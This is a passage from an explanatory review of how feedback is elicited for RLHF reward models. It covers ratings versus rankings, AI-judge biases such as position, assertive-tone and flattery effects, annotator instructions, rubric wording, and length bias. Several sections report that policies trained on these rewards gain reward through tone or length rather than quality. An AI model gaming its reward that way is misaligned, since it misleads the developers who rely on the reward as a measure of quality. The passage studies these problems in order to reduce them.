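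Even among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% showed an overall preference for one answer. A five-point scale can't record that two answers are both a 3 but one is slightly better. The preference question had no option for "equally good", so some of these preferences may be weak, though they remained after averaging over annotators who had worked independently.

### From the judgments to the trained system

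To test whether the feedback format affects trained models, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. They then had Alpaca write 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions and selected the answer each reward model scored highest. This "best-of-64" method applies the reward without retraining the language model. They measured the win rate of the selected answers against DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, counting ties as half a win. People judged the answers in both formats.

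| How people judged the selected answers | Gain from the ratings-trained selector | Gain from the rankings-trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| By ranking | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to an answer that Alpaca produced without any selection. A developer who tested by ranking would conclude that ranking data is twice as good, while one who tested by rating would see almost no difference. With 553 instructions, the sampling error of a single win rate is up to two points, so the ratings-trained selector's 0.7-point lead under rating is no evidence that each format favors the selector trained on it. The rankings-trained selector's 5.9-point lead under ranking is more substantial. Ratings produce more ties, which shrinks any difference in win rates, but probably not from 5.9 points to zero.

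The pattern is clearer in a follow-up that used a different kind of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the final judge. When GPT-3.5 ranked the answers, the selector trained on rankings won more often than the one trained on ratings (47.3% against 43.9%). When it rated them, the ratings-trained selector won more often (47.7% against 42.0%). Because the two reward models had used different training formulas, the researchers also converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the same formula as the rankings. The crossover remained, with the rankings-trained selector winning 47.3% against 45% under ranking and 42% against 46% under rating. This suggests that the crossover comes from the judgments rather than the training procedure, which makes it an elicitation artifact in the sense used earlier. However, GPT-3.5 provided both the training feedback and the final judgments, and the human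 results show only half of the crossover.

Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on preferences. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's score reflects how often it scores the better answer higher. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. The preference model only did this well when its training took account of how strongly annotators preferred an answer. The ordinary version, which uses only which answer they preferred, scored 91.5. A preference model that started from the ratings model reached 93.7, which suggests that the two kinds of judgment contain partly different information.

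These results are compatible with the earlier ones from Bansal and colleagues. NVIDIA's annotators saw both answers in both tasks, so the tasks differed in little besides whether annotators gave scores or made a choice. In the earlier study, the judge who rated an answer never saw the other one.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue that absolute scores track quality better than pairwise comparisons, at least with AI judges. They had four open-weight models judge pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, without changing its content. In one example, an answer wrongly states that 15 people boarded a bus at the terminal (the correct number is 38), and the assertive version calls this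 "indisputable".

After the rewrite, the judges switched to the previously losing answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the answers separately from 1 to 7. The three styles worked about equally well, and the two large judges did no better than the two small ones. Tripathi and colleagues also made low-ranked models' answers more assertive and recomputed a leaderboard. Those models climbed sharply under pairwise judging but moved much less under absolute scoring. Training a language model on the pairwise verdicts would likewise reward it for sounding assertive.

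A low rate of switching is good only if the judge also notices real differences. A judge who gave every answer a 6 would never switch, and absolute scoring did often give equal scores. A second set of prompts had formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed the rules equally well, absolute scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, and pairwise comparison in 2% to 7%. A tie is correct for these answers, but absolute scoring might also produce ties when one answer is better.

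Another part of the experiment partly answers this worry. For each prompt, the researchers compared an answer that followed all three formatting rules with answers that broke one, two or all of them. In both formats, judges generally identified the answer that followed the rules, and did so most reliably when the other answer broke more of them. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answers more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell substantially, especially for answers that broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed. The absolute scores therefore did reflect these differences in quality. But this was a favorable case for scoring answers alone, because a judge can check whether an answer uses bullet points without seeing another answer.

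In a test with less clear-cut differences between answers, absolute scores did miss a lot. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. Only 3.9% tied when it compared the answers directly. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied although a reference score favored one answer. Direct comparison nearly always named a winner in these pairs, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, but the scoring format hid the differences.

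The reference scores are only a proxy for quality. If confident prose raises them, a judge with the same bias would look accurate. Comparison also wasn't better for every use. When Landesberg had judges pick the best of four answers on a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

The two studies suggest that because scoring each answer alone leaves many pairs tied, it resists irrelevant style but also misses small differences. It suits tasks where a bad answer breaks a rule the judge can check. When answers are close and their differences matter, comparison is the better fit, as long as tone isn't the most visible difference.

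### What happens to the ties

People use the tie option far more than AI judges do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human annotators and two AI judges judged which of two dialogues would satisfy the user more. People answered "about the same" in 22% of their judgments, while GPT-5-mini did so in 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4, a Google model, in 0.6%. Replacing people with AI judges therefore removes many ties even if the form stays the same.

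The winners that AI judges pick instead may mean little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in each format. The average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet when comparing the answers directly, both judges usually picked a winner, and many of their verdicts were the same nearly every time. With so few pairs, this is suggestive at best. Consistent verdicts on nearly equal answers could reflect a small real difference that the scores are too coarse to show, as in Landesberg's data, or an irrelevant feature of the answers, as in Tripathi's.

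How developers handle ties can matter as much as how many they get. Suppose 100 pairs of answers differ only in tone. A judge who scores the answers separately ties 90 of the pairs, favors the assertive answer in 8 and the plain one in 2. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each side, the assertive answers get 53% of the vote, and the Bradley-Terry gap is ln(53/47), or 0.12. If the developer drops the ties, the assertive answers get 80% of the vote, and the gap is ln(8/2), or 1.39. The reward model would then put considerable weight on tone even though the judge was almost indifferent to it, unless other pairs in the data offset the effect. Dropping ties is common. Bansal and colleagues removed them from the rankings before training, and Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of pairs where annotators' preferences averaged out to about zero.

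Comparisons can also contradict one another, which separate scores can't. Tripathi and colleagues found cycles, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases with a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a large one. When the models ranked three answers at a time, replacing the third answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. No set of scores for individual answers can reproduce such judgments, so a reward model has to average over them.

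### Which answer comes first

The order of display strongly affects AI judges but, as far as these data show, has little effect on people. In NVIDIA's dataset, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also gave the second answer higher helpfulness scores more often, by a similar margin, so the second answers may have been better on average. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students preferred the first answer by 43% to 37%, but they had also scored those answers higher when they saw them alone.

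The usual test for AI judges is to show each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, found that it changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random error can't produce a figure that high. If a judge picks answer A with probability p regardless of order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the winner changes when it picks the first answer both times or the second answer both times. This happens with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%. Under this model, the judge Gemma followed the first position in about 88% of its choices, which implies a change of winner in 79% of pairs. Two other judges, Llama and Qwen, were below 50%, where the test can't separate position-following from ordinary error.

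The direction of the bias varies between models. Yagubyan's clearest case favored the first answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight AI judges compared answers containing advertisements, most favored the second version, one favored the first, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference in either condition. Scoring against a rubric doesn't remove the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that switching from a fixed to a balanced order changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The effect can be small, though. When AI judges ranked five answers at once in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), an answer's chance of coming first ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, where 20% would be neutral.

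Judges tend to follow position when they can't tell which answer is better. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with a benchmark's reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the answers were swapped, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed, which is about chance. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that inconsistent verdicts and disagreement with people both depend on how close the two answers are. A high rate of changed verdicts may therefore reflect many close pairs in the test as well as a poor judge.

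Randomizing the order prevents a reward model from learning to favor a position, but it doesn't recover the judgments lost to position bias. Suppose a judge would pick A over B 73% of the time on content, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If the judge instead picks by position in half of the cases and the order is random, A wins 61.5% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.47. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it learns a weaker preference than the judge would express on content alone. This shrinkage will be greater for qualities that are harder to judge, so they will count for less in the reward.

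### What seeing the other answer changes

Comparing answers instead of scoring them separately changes both what judges see and the kind of response they give. In a small additional test, Bansal and colleagues kept the kind of response the same, as Hsee had with the dictionaries, by having people rate both answers in a pair from 1 to 7 while seeing them together. The verdicts from these ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, about the same rate as between ratings and rankings. Seeing the other answer may therefore account for most of the original effect. But two rounds of ratings from these workers might disagree that often anyway, and the researchers didn't repeat the separate ratings to find out.

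The evidence is better for AI judges. In *MENLO* (2025), models graded how native-like answers sounded in 47 languages. They were up to 18 percentage points more accurate at identifying the answer people preferred when they scored two answers side by side instead of one at a time. The models gave scores both ways, so the improvement came from seeing the other answer. Evaluability predicts this improvement for qualities that are hard to judge alone, such as naturalness.

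*MENLO* also offers evidence on the remedy that worked in Hsee's CD changer study, telling people the range of values. Models that saw some graded examples before scoring single answers did only slightly better on preferences, and still trailed side-by-side scoring by 15 points on average. The examples may not show what a good answer to the particular prompt would contain, whereas a competing answer does. Human readers might benefit more from graded examples.

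Scoring texts one at a time is sometimes more accurate than comparing them. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), models judged political texts for traits such as grandstanding, and they tended to do better when prompted to score one text at a time than when prompted to compare two. Perhaps a trait with a fairly clear definition is easier to judge in a single text than overall quality is.

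Human judges can agree more when they compare items than when they score them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 15 experts score 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare the same paintings in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement), even after the researchers equalized the number of judgments. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage when students judged AI answers. One possible reason is that the experts used the five-point scale differently, which doesn't affect comparisons, whereas the students had no shared idea of what "quality" meant in either format.

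The prominence effect, in which people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose, poorly describes how AI judges choose. Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to consider only the formatting rules, but in pairwise comparison the judges still favored assertive answers that broke those rules. They gave more weight to the feature that was easiest to compare than to the one that was supposed to matter most. The people who preferred the story about the orange don't contradict the prominence effect in the same way, because neither answer had followed the instructions.

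The prediction from the dinnerware experiment remains untested, because none of these studies compared a good short answer with a longer version that adds useful points and one clumsy paragraph. A direct test would also need some readers to score and others to choose, and would need to vary separately whether they see one answer or two. The same readers would have to repeat at least one of these tasks, so that their ordinary inconsistency isn't mistaken for an effect of the format.

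## What the instructions and the rubric tell the judge to value

The judges in the comparison experiments received standards such as accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with the answers. Changing the standard can reverse which of two answers judges prefer, even if they see the answers side by side both times. Developers set the standard when they write guidelines for annotators or a rubric for an AI judge. They did this very differently in two sets of instructions from 2022.

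### A stated priority and an open question

OpenAI gave the InstructGPT labelers a detailed standard, then changed its order of priority. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Suppose a user asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures migraines. Answer A makes the claim, while Answer B declines and offers an honest advertisement instead. A labeler who follows the training instructions will probably pick A, and the same labeler will pick B in the evaluation, even though her own views haven't changed. The reward model is trained only on the first choice, so it learns to score A above B. The language model is then marked down in the evaluation for the kind of answer that the training data rewarded.

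In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers say they mostly let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be about as good value as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

The questions differed between two kinds of chat. In ordinary chats, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In adversarial (red-teaming) chats, they tried to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and picked the more harmful reply. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how Anthropic used these choices to train a model that gives harmful replies low scores. The Bradley-Terry formula allows this reversal because a 73% chance that people call A more harmful is also a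 73% chance that they call B less harmful.

A worker who picks the more harmful of two replies may think the other is harmful too. If one reply explains in detail how to break into a car and the other explains it vaguely, the data records the vague one as better. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which workers expressed more than the weakest preference, which removed many of the close calls.

The question also affected the conversations. Workers picked the more helpful reply in ordinary chats, which moved those chats in a beneficial direction, and the more harmful reply in adversarial chats, which moved them in a harmful direction. The two datasets therefore differed in both the conversations they covered and the quality workers were judging. Anthropic's researchers came to believe this difference had made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to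 have workers choose mainly the more beneficial reply, even when collecting data on harm.

### How much a list of principles leaves open

A developer might try to replace intuition with explicit principles, such as "avoid harm" and "be helpful". In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how often such principles would determine which of two answers is better. They distinguish three situations.

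- In a **consensus**, at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other. Asked whom to call in an emergency in the United States, "911" beats advice to call the emergency number.
- In a **conflict**, principles favor different answers. For a headache, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" does better at referring people to experts.
- Under **indifference**, no principle favors either answer. For staying healthy, a balanced diet and regular exercise are equally good suggestions.

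The researchers took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, which gathered principles from the public, and had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favored. They applied the list to Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. They also measured arbitrariness, their term for the share of consensus cases in which the annotator picked the other answer.

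| | Anthropic harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Annotators' choices against a consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The principles thus failed to settle about half of the pairs in one dataset and 61% in the other. In most of these pairs, the principles didn't conflict but favored neither option. Adding principles wouldn't necessarily help, because new ones that break ties are also likely to conflict with the old ones. Making principles more specific would instead leave more ties, because each would apply to fewer pairs.

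"Arbitrariness" is a harsh name for what the last row measures, because the annotators weren't given these 21 principles as instructions. The method also records a consensus for a reply when only one principle, such as "be helpful", favors it and the other twenty favor neither reply. A red-teaming worker asked to find the more harmful reply could go against this consensus and still answer correctly.

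The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. GPT-4o went against the consensus in under 1% of cases in the Anthropic data, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary disagreement between people must also account for some of the 28.9%. The figure is better evidence that annotators applied a different standard, or applied their own inconsistently, than that they chose at random.

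To find out what that standard was, Buyl and colleagues looked at the conflicts. They counted how often annotators sided with each principle against each other one, then gave every principle c a priority weight w(c) such that

P(annotator sides with c over d) = σ(w(c) − w(d)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of answers. In the Anthropic data, the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The lowest went to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. One would expect roughly this ranking from people looking for harm, so it is little evidence of how much the same workers value free speech in general. Many pairs of principles also conflicted only a few times, so the finer details of the ranking are unreliable.

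PKU-SafeRLHF allows a more direct test of the question's influence because it includes judgments of which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The researchers ranked the principles under each question and counted the pairs that appeared in opposite orders. The overall ranking differed from the helpfulness ranking on 25.6% of pairs and from the safety ranking on 32.1%. Two reward models trained on the overall judgments differed from the annotators' overall ranking on only about 16%. Changing the question therefore appears to have changed the ranking more than training a reward model on the judgments did.

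The language models trained with these reward models ranked the principles very differently from the annotators. For Llama on the Anthropic data, the distance between the two rankings was 71.2%, but it was already 69.0% before training. Buyl and colleagues measured this distance by asking the models to choose the better of two answers, and those choices may reveal little about the answers the models write.

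### Changing the question, the display or the training

Each of these datasets shows what annotators did under one set of instructions, but not what similar people would have done under another. The driving experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closer to showing this, because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions and told everyone how the game awards points.

In most of the experiments, the researchers tried to steer people toward judging a drive either by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions. For each standard, they wrote a formula to predict people's choices and tested whether an intervention made the predictions more accurate than in a control group.

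| Intervention | People per group | Toward points collected | Toward quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each drive's score on the standard | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training people to apply the standard | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

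In the first row, the researchers displayed the scores next to the drives but never told people to use them. An annotation page that shows a word count or a fact-checker's warning beside each answer might steer judgments in the same way, even if the guidelines mention neither.

Training worked well when people judged the game they had trained on. When they trained on the delivery game and then judged a new one, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth, only the simpler standard carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since working out the quality of decisions takes effort and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people's choices also already fitted the decision standard fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

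Changing the question had the weakest effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly toward points (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced a shift too small to distinguish from chance. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could now lead to a bad result through bad luck. To steer one group toward judging the expected result, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" That group's choices moved in the intended direction, but not significantly. They moved significantly toward judging the quality of decisions, which another group's question about better decision-making was supposed to encourage.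 That question again had no significant effect.

The researchers also trained reward functions on these choices, the step that matters for RLHF. Choices that agreed more closely with a standard usually produced better reward functions, but not always. People trained to judge by points did so reliably, yet the reward functions learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers think this is because more than one reward function may fit choices based on points alone. An instruction that is clear and well followed can therefore still yield data that are hard to learn from.

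### Judging for oneself or for a machine

Annotators also know what their judgments are for, whether or not the guidelines say much about it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether this knowledge changes people's choices. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing.

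In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half supposedly from other participants. About half learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. Everyone received 5% of their earnings from one randomly selected round as a bonus, so rejecting an unfair offer of $1 to $3 could cost at most 15 cents. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of these unfair offers than the control group. The two groups accepted fair offers about equally often.

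The trainers might have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would make them better ones later. To test this, a second experiment added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected significantly more than the control group. Self-interest can't easily explain why people training the AI for others rejected more than the control group, but feeling watched might, because the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group didn't.

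In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI also kept playing differently when the researchers invited them back and told them that their responses would no longer train one. Treiman and her colleagues conclude that the new way of playing had become a habit. The study covered five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU, the researchers' university.

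An ultimatum offer is very different from a paragraph of advice, and the participants didn't know how the AI would learn from them. The experiments still raise the question of whether annotators should choose the reply they enjoy or the one they think an AI should give. Most guidelines don't answer it, and "Which reply is better?" could mean either. An annotator might enjoy a rude joke but reject it because she doesn't think a chatbot should tell rude jokes to millions of people. Her choice is right if the developer wants to know how an AI should behave, but misleading if the developer wants to know what users enjoy.

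### Rewording a rubric

The prompt has to give an AI judge its standard every time, so two prompts with the same meaning should produce the same verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five language models, twelve datasets and six kinds of judging task. They used the original and four paraphrases of each judging prompt. For example, one version asked whether a reply was "understandable", and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". People who compared the prompts agreed that they mostly set the same task.

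When the researchers ran one prompt several times, a judge's verdicts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89. Agreement across paraphrases was far lower. The researchers report 0.24 overall, although their breakdown by task averages 0.40. Ten human annotators working from the same set of prompts reached 0.80. However, Subasic and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72.

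The effect depended on the task. Agreement averaged 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, but only 0.28 when they scored open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The rest of the prompt probably affects judgments more when the criterion is a broad word such as "quality".

Although the wordings often disagreed with each other, none was much better than the rest. On the three datasets with public human scores, the original prompt's correlation with those scores was within 0.02 of the best paraphrase's. This could happen if each wording adds its own errors to a shared signal, in which case their average should track human scores better than any one of them. The average of the five prompts did correlate better with human scores, at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single prompt.

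A developer who uses one prompt for a whole dataset puts that wording's errors into every label. If the errors depend on features of the answers, such as their tone, the reward model can learn those errors as though they were part of the standard. Varying the prompt from pair to pair would make such errors less consistent and so harder to learn, but it should help less with errors that all the wordings share.

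Rewording the prompt can also change which model appears best. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four language models under each of the five prompts. When the judge rated the correctness of answers to reading-comprehension questions, models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. For one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. It seems odd that the more objective task had the less stable ranking, but the four models may have answered the questions about equally well, so that a few changed scores could reorder them.

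In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this sensitivity with a method called RULERS. A language model first converts the rubric into a checklist, which the researchers reuse unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and must cite evidence from the text. Finally, a statistical step fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the marks into scores on the human scorers' scale.

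The researchers then paraphrased the rubrics or reversed the order of their criteria, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. RULERS's agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable, while agreement tended to shift more for methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric. The difference was smaller for a task with a short, simple rubric. Some of the stability may come from RULERS's final step, which fits scores to the human scale and can cancel the effect of wording that makes the judge uniformly stricter or more lenient. Hong and colleagues noticed a similar but weaker benefit in another method that adjusts its scores afterwards.

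Freezing the checklist locks in one interpretation of the rubric, which may be wrong. If the model turns "develops an argument" into "contains at least three paragraphs", it will apply that wrong test to every essay. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method also preserves any vagueness in the original rubric. Comparison with human scores offers some protection, and on essays RULERS agreed with human graders considerably better than direct scoring (0.71 against 0.46 with GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement). Applying the same statistical adjustment to the direct scores raised their agreement only to 0.54, so most of the advantage came from the earlier steps.

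### Reversing a rubric

A judge's verdict may also depend too little on what a criterion means. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the rubrics. They kept the conversation and the answer the same, so an answer that met the original criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa.

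In 1,000 conversations, the judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. In nearly all of the failures, it returned "not met" for both versions. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of LLaMA's, while it returned "met" for both versions for only 0.8% and 3.1%. Because the failures were so one-sided, the low rates of expected changes don't necessarily mean that the judge ignored the criteria most of the time.

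A judge can be right to mark both a criterion and its reversal "not met". Suppose the original criterion is "states the correct dose" and the reversed one is "states an incorrect dose". An answer that never mentions a dose meets neither. The verdict has to change only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one, in this case "does not state the correct dose". Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but a criterion can pass that check without being an exact negation. The low percentages may therefore reflect some loosely reversed criteria as well as a judge that chooses "not met" too readily.

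A companion experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, the judge assessed one answer written to satisfy it and another written to violate it. It got both right in 37.7% of cases and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave the two answers the same verdict. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of cases and both wrong in another 25%. These figures imply that the judge was correct on about 60% of the individual answers, which is a weak result even though some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

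Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier could predict some verdicts even if the judge considered the content, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, it can learn that answers seldom give an exact dose but often recommend seeing a doctor. The two experiments with reversals are therefore better evidence that the judge neglected the content.

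All of these verdicts came from one 7-billion-parameter model, much weaker than the judges leading developers can use in 2026, so they don't establish how often a strong judge makes the same mistake. Tripathi's judges, for example, could usually tell which answer followed a set of formatting rules.

### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

A good judge should keep its verdict when a criterion is paraphrased and change it when the criterion's meaning is negated. A judge can pass either test for bad reasons. A judge that always answers "not met" is stable under paraphrase but fails every exact reversal. A judge that reacts to superficial features of the wording may change its verdict when a criterion is reversed, but it will also do so when the criterion is merely rephrased.

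The two failures also affect a reward differently. For example, a rubric might give three points for the correct dose and one for clear writing. If the judge marks the dose criterion "not met" for every answer, the scores differ only in clarity, and training rewards clear writing whether or not the dose is correct. If the judge instead reacts to the wording of the dose criterion, some answers gain or lose three points because of how the developer happened to phrase it.

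To detect either problem, the developer would have to run the judge on answers whose correct verdicts are already known, using several wordings of each criterion, plus its exact negation. Reviewing the rubric would not reveal it, because the rubric is fine in either case.

### When an instruction is doing its job

The elicitation format includes the instructions, so the earlier definition of an elicitation artifact would cover the effect of every guideline that works. It may seem unfair to call these effects artifacts, because instructions are meant to change judgments. A teacher who grades for spelling will rank essays differently from one who grades for argument, and neither is biased for following the grading scheme.

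It is more useful here to define **specification** more narrowly, as an effect of an instruction that the developer intended and that follows from the instruction's meaning. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning should then produce the same effect, and reversing the instruction should produce the opposite one. An effect that depends on incidental wording, or a side effect that nobody chose, is an artifact.

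OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first was specification, because the labelers who followed it were doing what the developer had asked, even if one disagrees with the decision. Anthropic also asked for the more harmful reply deliberately, but the trouble this caused in training a model to be both helpful and harmless was a side effect that the researchers later tried to avoid. In the driving experiments, a question about immediate outcomes means something different from a question about preference, so the resulting shift toward points counts as specification. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" produced an artifact, because its only significant effect was to move them toward a standard the researchers had not intended.

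The distinction is harder to apply when the developer hasn't decided what to ask for. If the guidelines leave "harmful" to the workers' intuition, workers can disagree while all following the instructions, and their differences may be exactly what the developer wants to learn. But the results then depend heavily on who the workers are, and a different group could produce a different reward model from the same guidelines.

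Detailed guidelines also limit what the judgments can be evidence for. If developers instruct annotators to put truthfulness first, a reward model that favors truthful answers shows that the annotators followed the guidelines, not that people value truth above kindness. This is a serious problem when developers consult annotators as representatives of the public, because a detailed instruction may settle the question that the public was supposed to answer. It is not a problem when annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, which is one of the three roles that Coyne describes.

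Even an instruction that works as intended can have effects that the paraphrase and reversal tests miss. Suppose a developer tells annotators to prefer medical answers that refer the user to a doctor. Annotators follow the instruction under any wording and do the opposite when told to. But they may also become more cautious generally and mark down answers that give a plain diagnosis, which the developer never asked for. To detect this, the developer could collect judgments with and without the instruction on pairs in which both answers refer the user to a doctor. The instruction gives no reason to prefer either answer in these pairs, so any change it causes in the judgments is an artifact.

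## Why longer answers earn more reward

OpenAI and Anthropic asked annotators to choose helpful answers, not long ones. Reward models trained on such judgments still tend to score long answers higher, and language models trained on those scores write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of this growth in length to the reward models. Researchers had noticed the growth early but mostly dismissed it as a by-product of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

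The experiments ran the whole training procedure on three datasets with different kinds of labels. For WebGPT, people compared two long answers to a general question. Stack uses technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The answer written without that instruction was labeled as preferred, without human judgment.

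Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and from 203 to 257 on Stack.

### Comparing rewards at equal length

To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges. Within each group, they measured how much the average reward changed with training. They then averaged these changes, giving more weight to groups with more answers, to estimate how much the reward rose among answers of similar length.

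Suppose 100-token answers score an average of 1 and 200-token answers score an average of 2, both before and after training. If the language model switches from 100-token answers to 200-token answers during training, its average reward rises by 1. The entire gain comes from length, because answers of the same length score no better than before.

| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
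|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The WebGPT figure is based on limited data, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers held the language model closer to its starting point, which kept its answers shorter, the share rose to 15%. The Stack figure may make the reward model look better than it is, because answers there were already near the maximum length and the language model had little room to gain reward by writing more.

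The measure also attributes to length any gain from things that come with length. If a longer answer scores higher because it includes a warning that the shorter one left out, the length share includes that gain.

### Rewarding nothing but length

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|.

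The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Training kept the usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model. The table shows win rates against that original model, and includes a simpler method that samples eight answers and keeps the longest.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight answers |
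|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |

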